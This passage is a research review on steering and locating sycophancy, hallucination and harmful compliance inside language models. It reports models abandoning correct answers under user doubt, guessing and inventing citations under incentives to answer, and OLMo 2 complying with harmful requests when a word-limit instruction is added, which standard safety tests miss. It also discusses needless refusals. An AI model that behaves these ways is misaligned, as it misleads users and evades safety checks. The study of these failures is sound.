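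The researchers tested Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on TruthfulQA. They trained probes to distinguish sycophantic from non-sycophantic replies and used the probes' weights as steering directions. In Gemma, probes reached 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream and 97.3% on MLP outputs. Only a small group of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, had highly accurate probes. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer after steering at each of these locations.

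| Change to the model | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to be truthful and not agree blindly | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random directions in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in the MLPs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe directions in selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

Probes could detect sycophancy almost perfectly in Gemma's residual stream, but steering there had no effect on sycophancy in Gemma, and in Llama it had no more effect than steering the heads in random directions. As in the earlier experiments, finding information in one place did not guarantee that a change there would work.

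The reported percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, about a fifth of TruthfulQA. If that is right, steering the heads reduced Gemma's reversals from 35 of 86 correct answers to 31 of 90, a change that could easily be due to chance. Llama's fell from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, which is much less likely to be due to chance. Steering the same heads in random directions also reduced Llama's reversals, to 38 of 89, so part of the improvement may come from disturbing those heads in any direction.

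The same reconstructed counts suggest that the steered models still corrected their real mistakes when challenged. This matters because a model could also score well on this test by sticking to its first answers, right or wrong. Llama corrected 18 wrong first answers after steering, compared with 20 before. Gemma corrected 29, up from 19, which accounts for more than half of the rise in its second-answer accuracy from 42.6% to 53.6%.

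Steering the heads had little effect on the accuracy of first answers, which rose from 52.4% to 54.8% for Gemma and fell from 51.8% to 51.2% for Llama. But steering four of Llama's MLP layers at once lowered first-answer accuracy to 41.5%, and steering several MLP layers often produced repetitive or incoherent text. Stronger steering of the heads also moved the models' output probabilities further from their original values. Genadi and colleagues did not examine how this affected writing style or other behaviours.

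The benefit was smaller on other questions. Gemma's reversal rate fell from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU. Llama's rate on MMLU fell from 63.9% to 58.8%, close to the 58.3% reached with the written instruction, which requires no access to the model's internals.

In some examples, the steered model still told the user they were right to question it, apologised, and then repeated its correct answer. Steering kept the answer correct but did not remove the deferential tone. A user who wants accurate answers may not mind, but a developer who wants to change the tone would need another fix.

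The selected heads have a plausible role in sycophancy. While the model wrote its second answer, the 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended mostly to the user's doubt and the model's apology, whereas the 32 with the least accurate probes spread their attention more evenly. But this doesn't show that the selected heads cause sycophancy, because better edits at other heads might work as well, as Wang and Veitch found for truthfulness. Genadi and colleagues compared their directions with random ones, but not with equally well-trained edits at other heads.

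Resisting doubt proved to be different from knowing the facts. A direction from earlier work on truthfulness improved both Gemma's first and second answers but hardly changed how often the model abandoned correct ones. Its average cosine similarity with the sycophancy direction was −0.22, and the two directions shared only about a third of their 32 most important attention heads.

### Less agreement with users who are right

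Other evidence on steering against sycophancy is mixed. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no usable direction for giving in to pushback in either model. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) compares the usual single direction with features that strengthen steadily as replies become more sycophantic, and reports better steering with those features.

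A direction can reduce sycophancy even if it wasn't derived from sycophantic examples. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used ready-made directions for personas. According to the summary in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, those associated with doubt and scrutiny achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction from a purpose-built sycophancy direction, although they were largely unrelated to it geometrically. So sycophancy, like refusal, responds to several different directions. Very strong steering damaged the Qwen model in some conditions, which made real improvements hard to tell from a general breakdown.

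Steering a model away from sycophancy may also stop it agreeing with users who are right. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that activations clearly distinguish sycophantic agreement from factual agreement, but a steering direction calculated from both together did not appear to target one more than the other. Such a direction could make a model contradict someone who says that Paris is the capital of France. Refusal involves the same trade-off, because suppressing one direction reduces useful refusals along with harmful ones. The trade-off may be avoidable, since the persona directions reportedly preserved accuracy when the user was right.

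*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) found that it was easier to make a model sycophantic by strengthening a sycophancy feature than to make it independent by suppressing that feature. An experiment that only induces sycophancy can therefore make suppressing the feature look like a better remedy than it is.

In the same study, researchers also used the feature during training. Suppose a set of sycophantic training examples requires an activation of 10 along the feature's direction. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights so that they supply all 10. If researchers add 8 during training, the weights have to supply only 2, and once the researchers stop adding the 8, the model is less sycophantic than it would otherwise have been. Subtracting 8 has the opposite effect, because the weights must then supply 18. Adding the direction therefore makes a running model more sycophantic, but adding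 it during training can limit how much sycophancy a model learns from bad examples. It doesn't by itself remove sycophancy that the model already has.

### Three personas that give in for different reasons

Steering sycophancy with one direction assumes that it is one behaviour. Jain and colleagues, whose injection experiment was described earlier, tested that assumption in Gemma-2-9B-it. They wrote prompts for three personas. One agrees out of warmth, one flatters to win approval, and one gives in to avoid conflict. These personas and a neutral one responded to the same 948 situations, including one in which a doctor praises a patient who has unspoken worries about her treatment.

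The replies were hard to tell apart. A language model correctly identified which of five personas (the four above and a deliberately blunt one) had written each reply 57.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. It recognised only 18.7% of the conflict-avoiding replies. But probes on the activations identified the persona perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

The researchers subtracted the activations for the neutral persona in the same situation, then found the main directions in what remained. For the injection test, they added each persona's average shift along eight of these directions to neutral runs at layer 18. For the removal test, they ablated 32 directions from persona runs at layer 22.

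| Variety of sycophancy | Share of shift recovered by injection | Standard deviation | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.8% |
| Warm | 0.86 | 2.30 | 6.3% |
| Conflict-avoiding | 0.40 | 2.32 | 1.2% |

Only the flattering result is reliable. With a standard deviation of 2.3, the other two injections often overshot badly or pushed the behaviour the wrong way. The results also varied greatly with the number of directions. For the conflict-avoiding persona, the recovered share was 1.53 with four directions, 0.40 with eight and 0.12 with sixteen.

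The removal figures are weak evidence of redundancy. A score of 0% means that removing the directions disrupted the model's next-token predictions no more than removing random ones, and 100% means it disrupted them as much as setting the whole layer's output to zero. But zeroing a layer destroys far more than sycophancy. Suppose it changes the predictions by 10 units, while replacing the flattering persona with the neutral one changes them by 0.5. Removing directions that carried all of the flattery would then score only about 5%. A figure under 7% shows that these directions carry a small part of everything the layer does, but the model may still have stopped being sycophantic. Checking this would require reading the replies it wrote after the removal.

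A model playing a part may not reveal much about ordinary sycophancy, so the researchers also wrote 80 scenarios without personas, in which the pressure came from the situation. A vulnerable person sought reassurance, agreeing could lead to a promotion, or a hostile person threatened retaliation. Twenty neutral scenarios provided a comparison. New probes distinguished the three kinds of pressure with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18.

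That check is limited because each variety had its own kind of situation. The probes may have learned to tell a hostile boss from a worried friend, regardless of what the model was about to reply. Probes trained on the persona runs did little better than chance (33.3%) on the new scenarios at layer 18. Correcting for a general shift caused by the persona prompts raised accuracy to 58.3% at that layer and 81.7% at layer 22. The corresponding directions in the two settings had cosines of only 0.08 to 0.12. These results, all from one model, show that the representations overlap, but a fix developed on personas might not work on ordinary conversations.

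### How a compact signal can come from shared parts

Flattery was the easiest kind of sycophancy to reproduce with a few directions, but Jain and colleagues found no heads specialised in it among the 96 attention heads they examined across six layers. Ablating any of 26 heads disrupted the warm persona at least one and a half times as much as the flattering and conflict-avoiding personas. No head was similarly specific to conflict avoidance either. Flattery and conflict avoidance seem to rely on heads that all three personas share.

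For example, suppose ten heads all respond to any persona that likes to please. For the flatterer, each head adds 3 units along an "agree" direction and 1 along a "praise" direction. For the conflict-avoider, each adds 3 along "agree" and 1 along a "hedge" direction. The heads then add a total of 30 units along "agree" to the residual stream for both personas, plus 10 along "praise" for the flatterer or 10 along "hedge" for the conflict-avoider.

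A probe can tell the personas apart perfectly by checking for praise or hedging. Adding 30 units of agreement and 10 of praise to a neutral run reproduces the flatterer in one step. But none of the ten heads is used only for flattery, and ablating any one of them removes only a tenth of the signal. Flattery is therefore compact where researchers read or steer it, even though the computation that produces it is spread across the heads. Phi-4's sign errors had a similar structure, with about 15 layers contributing along one direction.

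It is less clear whether the shared heads also back one another up. When the researchers ablated six important heads together, the disruption was only 17% to 24% of the sum of the separate effects, which they interpret as the heads compensating for one another. But if the heads were backups, like the two rocks thrown at the bottle, the joint effect should be larger than the sum. A smaller joint effect fits better with heads that work in a chain or partly cancel each other out. With ten heads, the joint effect exceeded the sum by 48% for flattery and 27% for conflict avoidance, so there may also be some backup.

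### Refusal and sycophancy under the same test

Both studies included Gemma-2-9B-it, so their results can be roughly compared. Cosine similarities between the directions for the three varieties of sycophancy were 0.63 to 0.87 at layer 18, while those between the directions for the 11 categories of refusal were typically 0.4 to 0.6 at layer 20. By this measure, sycophancy is the more unified behaviour. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the three persona prompts all describe someone who gives way easily, while Joad and colleagues chose varied reasons for refusing. Still, it doesn't support the idea that refusal has one direction and sycophancy has many.

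Much of the apparent difference between refusal and sycophancy comes from how researchers define success. The strongest results for refusal measure how reliably steering makes a model refuse. For sycophancy, Genadi and colleagues had the harder aim of stopping the model from giving in without making its answers worse. Sycophancy looks nearly as easy to control as refusal when researchers try to induce it, at least for the flattering persona. Removing needless refusals while keeping the necessary ones looks nearly as difficult as reducing sycophancy.

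Developers can still expect more dependable control over how often a model refuses than over how often it gives in to users. Steering towards refusal worked strongly in all three models that Joad and colleagues tested, apart from one direction in Qwen that had no effect. Steering against sycophancy worked well in Llama, but its effect was doubtful in Gemma-3 and apparently absent in two other small models. Even dependable control over how often a behaviour occurs is enough only when every instance of it should become rarer, which is not true of refusal or agreement.

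A correction for refusal or sycophancy has to depend on the case. In the study of needless questions, the most successful steering acted only when a probe indicated that the request was clear. For refusal, the separate representation of harm might similarly indicate when to steer. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* describes earlier work which suggests that models that give in still represent the correct answer internally but override it, so that representation might be the signal for sycophancy. Joad et al. and Genadi et al. steered every reply in the same way, so their results don't show how well a conditional correction would work.

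## Hallucination: errors built into the training objective, and the search for responsible neurons

A model that hallucinates often doesn't represent the right answer internally, whereas one that gives in to a user's doubts may still do so. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three gave wrong answers instead of saying they didn't know.

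Kalai and colleagues argue that models hallucinate because of how developers train and grade them. If so, hallucination is a clear case of a failure with a distributed cause, since the training objective shapes every weight. Other researchers have found that under 0.1% of a model's neurons predict when it will hallucinate. If those neurons also cause the errors, developers might be able to reduce hallucination by turning the neurons down.

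### Writing true statements is harder than recognising them

The theory first appeared in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). It compares writing with sorting valid statements from errors. Half the statements are valid ones from the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this sorting because it gives every statement a probability. If a question has 364 possible wrong answers, the model labels an answer valid when its probability is above 1/364, and wrong otherwise.

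Kalai and colleagues proved that the model's error rate in writing can't fall below a limit set by its error rate in sorting:

writing error ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

- V is the largest number of valid answers that any question has.
- E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.
- δ compares the answers above the threshold in two ways. It is the gap between the share of the model's own output that they make up and their share of the training text.

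Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person the training data never mentions. The correct date and "I don't know" are both valid answers, so V is 2, and the other 364 dates are errors, so E is 364. A model with no information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, and therefore labels them all as errors. It mislabels the true date, which makes up half of the sorting task, so its sorting error is 50%. Here δ is zero, and the limit is 100% − 0.5% = 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364 in 365, or 99.7%.

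The general proof compares how much probability the training text and the model each place on answers below the threshold. Suppose 20% of the training text consists of valid answers to which the model assigns a probability below the threshold. If δ is zero, answers below the threshold also make up 20% of the model's output. At most about 0.5% of the output can be valid answers of this kind, since each question has at most two valid answers and each gets a probability below 1/364. At least about 19.5% of the output must therefore be wrong.

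Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities up or down. A model with a small δ is calibrated in a weak sense, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur in the text. The limit therefore applies to base models, which have had only pretraining. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's blog post about the preprint, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

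The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users ask the same mix of questions as the text answers. Neither assumption holds for real models, so Kalai and colleagues expect them to do worse. Because the proof applies even to error-free text, a model would still hallucinate after developers had removed every false sentence from its training data.

### Facts that appear only once

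Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can know only the ones it has read. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues tied the error rate to the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose ten sentences give birthdays: five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two, from obituaries, each give a different unknown person's. The share is 20%.

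The model may have memorised both obituaries and so get those two birthdays right. They matter because they help estimate how much the sample has missed, using a method Alan Turing devised. If a fifth of the sentences so far concern someone who appears only once, about a fifth of future sentences will probably concern someone new. A calibrated model can only guess the new people's birthdays.

The exact result assumes that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of all other answers, with only one way to write it. With at least 99% probability, the error rate is then at least

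s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of once-only facts and N is the number of training examples. With s at 20%, a billion examples and δ at zero, a model gets at least 18.9% of birthdays wrong. With a million examples the guarantee weakens to 7.7%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is almost certainly no higher than about s, so the limit is nearly as strong as it could be.

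Many hallucinations don't fit this pattern. People usually mention a publication in several places, so references should seldom appear only once in the training data, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

Some errors seem to have a much narrower source. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has only one. Models read that word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly. So "hallucination" covers failures with different causes, and a fix for one may not help with another.

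### How accuracy scores reward guessing

Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining, can teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks give developers a reason not to teach this. Most award 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to score responses out of 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for an unhelpful response, but 5 or 6 for a fair one that contains hallucinations.

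They propose adding a penalty for errors and stating it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence above which answering should pay. For a model with probability p of being right:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. (The preprint gives this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. The 2026 article gives 3.)

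OpenAI compares two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks slightly higher. But if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and an abstention scores 0, o4-mini averages −2.01 points per question and GPT-5-thinking-mini averages −0.56. Both would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

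The newer model's advantage seems to come from declining to answer more often rather than from greater knowledge. When Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison, GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% of questions and wrong on 20.8%, while o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. They then told both models that errors carried no penalty and that they should always guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its errors rose to 76.7%.

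These figures also show that GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have gotten wrong. When told to guess, it answered about an additional 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. Roughly 9% of the extra answers were therefore right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave when free to abstain. Steering every reply along a refusal direction failed to make abstention selective in this way.

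### A check that cuts errors and lowers accuracy

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models. They also tried a simple remedy in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and says "I don't know" if they don't. The error rates below are calculated from the article's scores with and without a 1-point penalty, and rounding may shift them by about a point.

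| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors in three models and a third in Claude. It works without access to the model's internals or a theory of why the model hallucinates, but it requires extra computation for every question. It also lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points in all four models, so a developer who ranked models by accuracy would reject it.

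When the questions stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved the scores at every penalty. With no penalty, abstaining can't raise the score, so the researchers replaced the agreement check with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers. This raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points. The result shows that using two answers in a way that suits the stated rule can improve scores, but it doesn't show that any single remedy works under every rule.

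Stating a 1-point penalty in the prompt helped even without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still scored below zero without the check, so they kept answering when they should have abstained. Stating the penalty changed how often the models guessed without making their confidence reliable.

### What the grading argument leaves unproven

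These experiments show that accuracy scores make a useful remedy look harmful. They don't show that developers have rejected remedies for this reason, or that a model trained under a different scoring rule would hallucinate less. OpenAI, at least, accepted somewhat lower accuracy when it released a model that abstained on half of SimpleQA.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another possible incentive to guess besides benchmarks, the reward models that developers use in post-training. These models learn from human ratings, and raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. If reward models do encourage guessing, developers could correct every public benchmark and still train their models to guess.

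Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, objects that Kalai and colleagues name two contributors to hallucination, a model's inability to recall a fact and its reward for answering rather than abstaining, but don't separate them by experiment. Naboulsi tried to do so with 900 questions about law, science and medicine. A third called for well-known sources, a third for obscure ones and a third for sources that don't exist. If a model invents citations only because it can't recall the real ones, it should do so about equally often for obscure and nonexistent sources.

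Across twelve versions of open models from different stages of training, the rate of invented citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after it. Explicitly asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in base models overall. This looks like an effect of incentives, but the results did not support Naboulsi's main preregistered prediction, that the increase would be greatest where inventing a source was most tempting.

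Naboulsi concludes that reward is a possible but unproven cause. The study didn't vary the reward during training, and post-trained models may invent more citations because they are better at following a request to cite. They also cite more, which gives them more chances to invent one. To settle the question, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models under different rewards.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

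Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched inside the network instead. The neurons they studied are the individual numbers that an MLP layer computes between its two weight matrices, the same numbers that form the key in ROME. The search had three steps:

1. The researchers asked a model each question from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong.
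2. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer.
3. They trained a classifier to recognise hallucinated answers from these contributions, with a penalty that forced it to ignore nearly all the neurons. They called those that it counted as signs of hallucination H-neurons.

In six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, H-neurons made up 1 to 35 of every 100,000 neurons. Classifiers that used these neurons correctly classified 70% to 84% of new TriviaQA answers, half of which were hallucinated. Classifiers that used the same number of random neurons correctly classified 56% to 68%. The H-neuron classifiers' accuracy was 66% to 76% on biomedical questions. On questions about invented things, such as a nonexistent medicine, their accuracy ranged from 97% in Llama-3.3-70B to 43% in Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than guessing.

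A neuron can predict an error without causing it, so Gao and colleagues tested for a causal role by multiplying the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They then checked whether the model accepted a false premise (such as a question about cats' feathers), believed a misleading text in the prompt, dropped a correct answer when the user expressed doubt, or followed harmful instructions. Amplifying the neurons generally increased all four behaviours and suppressing the neurons reduced them, although the effect was uneven in some models. The researchers call the common tendency over-compliance and see hallucination as one form of it, in which the model supplies an answer because the user expects one.

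But none of the four tests measured how often a model gives wrong answers to ordinary factual questions, so the causal evidence is more about over-compliance than hallucination itself. Suppressing the neurons could also do harm, because a model that trusts the text in its prompt less will resist misleading text but may also ignore a correct document or an updated fact, such as the ones LightEdit adds to the prompt. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that simply turning the neurons up or down is not enough for effective control.

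### Different neurons from one search to the next

The classifier's penalty makes the classifier unreliable for locating a cause. When two neurons nearly always rise and fall together, either one predicts hallucination as well as the other, so the classifier keeps one almost arbitrarily and drops the other. The list of selected neurons can therefore be short even if many neurons carry the signal.

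Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, checked for this in Gemma 3 4B with three sets of questions. Their searches selected 22 neurons, 19 of which had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When they repeated the search on resampled data, the overlap between the selected sets was 0.45 to 0.69, where 1 means identical. For two sets of ten neurons, an overlap of 0.47 means they share about six. A classifier that spreads its weight across correlated neurons ranked at most a quarter of the selected neurons among its most important.

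The predictions were still better than guessing, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Detection scored 0.81 on TriviaQA and 0.97 on biomedical questions, but only 0.63 on a set of web questions. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the signal is real but that the search doesn't find a unique set of neurons responsible for it. Their evidence comes from two closely related 4-billion-parameter models, and they checked for correlated neurons in only one.

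It is less clear whether the signal is the same for every subject. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions, although classifiers trained on one set still worked on the others, with scores from 0.63 to 0.87. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found much weaker transfer across six subjects in five models, with an average score of 0.783 within a subject and 0.563 across subjects. But their subjects included judging the mood of financial news, making moral judgments and spotting flaws in computer code, and they counted any wrong answer as a hallucination. A classifier trained on trivia may detect invented facts in general but be no use for spotting a faulty program.

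### What suppressing the neurons achieves

Cavus and colleagues did test suppression on factual questions, but it didn't work as a repair. In Gemma 3 4B, setting the selected neurons to zero lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%. They treat this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, because the drop was statistically significant and suppressing random neurons in the same layers didn't reproduce it. Doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%.

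Accuracy may be the wrong measure here, for the reason that Kalai and colleagues give. The judging method that Cavus and colleagues describe counts an explicit refusal as incorrect. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right, and suppressing some neurons then makes it abstain on 20:

- If the 20 are a random mix, it loses 10 right answers and 10 wrong ones. With a penalty of 3, its total score rises from −100 to −80.
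- If 18 of the 20 would have been wrong, it keeps 48 right answers and 32 wrong ones, and its score rises to −48.

Accuracy falls in both cases, to 40% and 48%, so an accuracy test would make even the second intervention, which is quite useful, look harmful. The 2.4-point drop in Gemma could reflect more abstentions, more errors or both. Reporting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately would show which.

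### Whether the two accounts conflict

The statistical theory and the neuron studies are compatible if the neurons only carry a tendency to answer. Pretraining could create that tendency across billions of sentences, and the network could express it through a fairly compact signal, much as it does with flattery. Gao and colleagues found that their classifiers still worked on the base models and that fine-tuning had barely changed the H-neurons. They take this as support for the theory. The finding suggests that the signal dates from pretraining, but the theory doesn't predict that a few neurons will carry it, since a network that spread its guessing evenly across every neuron would fit the theory just as well.

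The training-objective and neuron accounts of hallucination would conflict if someone claimed that a few neurons are the whole cause. Reducing those neurons' activity can't supply a fact the model never read, such as a person's birthday, so at best the model will decline to answer. Editing methods can add the fact, but only if a developer already knows it is missing.

For now, the check that compares two answers is a better repair than suppressing neurons. In GPT-5, it lowered the error rate by 30 points and the rate of correct answers by 7. Researchers have not reported a similar result for H-neurons, and they may have to select different neurons for each subject.

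Changing what developers reward could make abstention a lasting habit, but it would require retraining, and no study described here has tested changing the reward alone. The single scoring rule that creates the incentive to guess is easier to identify than to remove, because most major benchmarks use it and different organisations control them. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. A model that learned to abstain only when a question stated a penalty could keep guessing in ordinary conversations.

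## Tracing failures to training data and removing it

Some model failures come from bad examples in the training data. A developer who could find those examples, remove them and retrain the model might fix such a failure without locating anything inside the network. However, removing false sentences from the training data would not stop a model hallucinating.

The training examples that cause a failure are easy to find when the text contains an obvious sign of it, such as the creature words that OpenAI filtered out of its training data. A tendency to help with dangerous requests has no such sign, and the examples responsible may be scattered among hundreds of thousands of others, so researchers use data attribution to find them.

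### Two ways to estimate an example's effect

The surest way to measure a training example's effect is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models. Doing this for every example would take too much compute, so researchers estimate the effect instead.

Influence functions estimate how a behaviour would change if one example counted slightly more in training. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula as

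influence of z = −(∇φ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

- z is the training example.
- φ is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the probability of a harmful reply. ∇φ lists how φ changes as each weight increases.
- ℓ(z) is the model's error on the example, and ∇ℓ(z) lists how that error changes as each weight increases.
- H describes how sharply the error on the whole training set curves as the weights change. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

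The factor −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z) is how the weights would shift if the example were given extra emphasis. Multiplying it by ∇φ gives the resulting change in the behaviour.

Suppose a model had only two weights, and H had 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose also that ∇φ were (2, 1). An example with ∇ℓ of (−2, −1) would shift the weights by (0.5, 1), so its influence would be 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2. An example with ∇ℓ of (2, −1) would shift them by (−0.5, 1), so its influence would be zero. Removing the first example should weaken the behaviour, while removing the second should make no difference.

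For a real model, H would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. The formula also treats examples one at a time and can't show how they interact.

The second method compares internal activations. Researchers find a direction for the behaviour, then check whether each training example pushes the model's activations along it. Kowal and colleagues show that this method follows from the influence formula if one replaces two of its matrices, H and the one that connects the training example to the test prompt, with matrices that treat all directions alike. In their test, the simplest activation method scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds.

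Both methods produce only a ranking. To find out whether the top examples caused the failure, researchers have to remove them and retrain.

### Contaminated preferences in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, did this for a failure that nobody had planted. They studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model that AllenAI released along with its training data and intermediate versions. In one stage of training, AllenAI used direct preference optimization (DPO) on 378,341 preference pairs, each with a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one. DPO makes the model more likely to write responses like the accepted ones and less likely to write ones like the rejected ones.

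After DPO, the model still refused most harmful requests, but it sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 prompts of this kind, 7.63% of its answers were harmful. Before DPO, the model almost never gave a harmful answer, with or without the added instruction. Standard safety tests miss this failure because they present harmful requests on their own.

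The researchers didn't know about the failure in advance. They compared how DPO had changed the model's replies with the changes each training pair encouraged, then grouped similar cases. One group involved more bold type, another longer replies to greetings, and a third compliance with harmful requests. A person still had to read the groups and recognise which one was dangerous.

They traced the failure in four steps:

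1. They collected 150 prompts to which the model gave harmful answers only after DPO and only with the added instruction.
2. They ran a harmful and a harmless answer to each prompt through the pre-DPO model and subtracted the average activations for the harmless answer from those for the harmful one. The average of the 150 differences gave a direction for the failure.
3. For every training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the accepted one.
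4. They ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the direction.

In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected response refused. AllenAI had collected responses from 20 models, asked GPT-4o to grade them, and accepted the one with the highest grade. For some harmful requests, GPT-4o evidently gave the highest grade to a compliant answer.

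Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data in several ways and retrained the model from the pre-DPO version each time.

| Change to the preference data | Harmful answers | Maths accuracy | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63% | 72.5% | 6.8% |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.67% | 72.0% | 8.8% |
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 2.86% | 72.9% | 9.2% |
| Switch the labels of 30,000 random pairs | 4.96% | 68.5% | 10.8% |
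| Switch the labels of the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 1.66% | 68.2% | 11.2% |
| Remove all pairs involving four source models | 1.17% | 74.2% | Not reported |

Removing the top-ranked pairs cut harmful answers by 63%. Switching the labels on those pairs, so that training favoured the refusal, cut harmful answers by 78%. The largest reduction, 85%, came from removing every pair involving any of four source models whose accepted responses appeared unusually often near the top of a related ranking.

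Part of the benefit from switching labels does not depend on attribution. Switching the labels on 30,000 random pairs also cut harmful answers by 35%, probably because it weakened the preference training that had introduced the failure. The random switch lowered maths accuracy almost as much as the targeted one did, so this side effect seems to come from reversing many preferences, regardless of which ones.

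Removing the top-ranked pairs had milder side effects. Scores for maths and following instructions hardly changed. Needless refusals rose from 6.8% to 9.2%, but they rose with every altered dataset tested for them, even those with only random pairs removed. The original figure may therefore have been low by chance.

Some extra refusals would make sense, though. In one of the pairs that matched the failure, the user asked for a medieval-sounding insult for someone called Toby. The accepted response called him "dumber than a turnip", and the rejected one was a refusal. Many people would consider the insult harmless and the refusal unnecessary, so it isn't obvious that this pair was contaminated.

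### How narrow the cause was

The 30,000 pairs are about 8% of the data, which is a lot for a localized cause. But a much smaller set seems to account for about half of the failure. Xiao and Aranguri also had a language model rate how much more toxic each accepted response was than the rejected one. Removing the 3,000 pairs with the largest difference, under 1% of the data, lowered harmful answers to 3.48%. Removing the top 30,000 by the same ranking resulted in a rate of 3.61%.

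The activation method did worse than the toxicity ratings with 3,000 pairs (5.13%) and better with 30,000. Ranking the whole dataset with it cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for the toxicity ratings. None of the methods eliminated the failure.

The four source models were only modestly over-represented in the top 3,000, so the result for them is weaker evidence of a narrow cause than it appears. InternLM-2.5-20B was the most over-represented, with 1.44% of its accepted responses in the top 3,000, compared with 0.79% of all accepted responses. The four models had also written about a quarter of the accepted responses in the dataset, so removing their responses meant discarding at least that much data.

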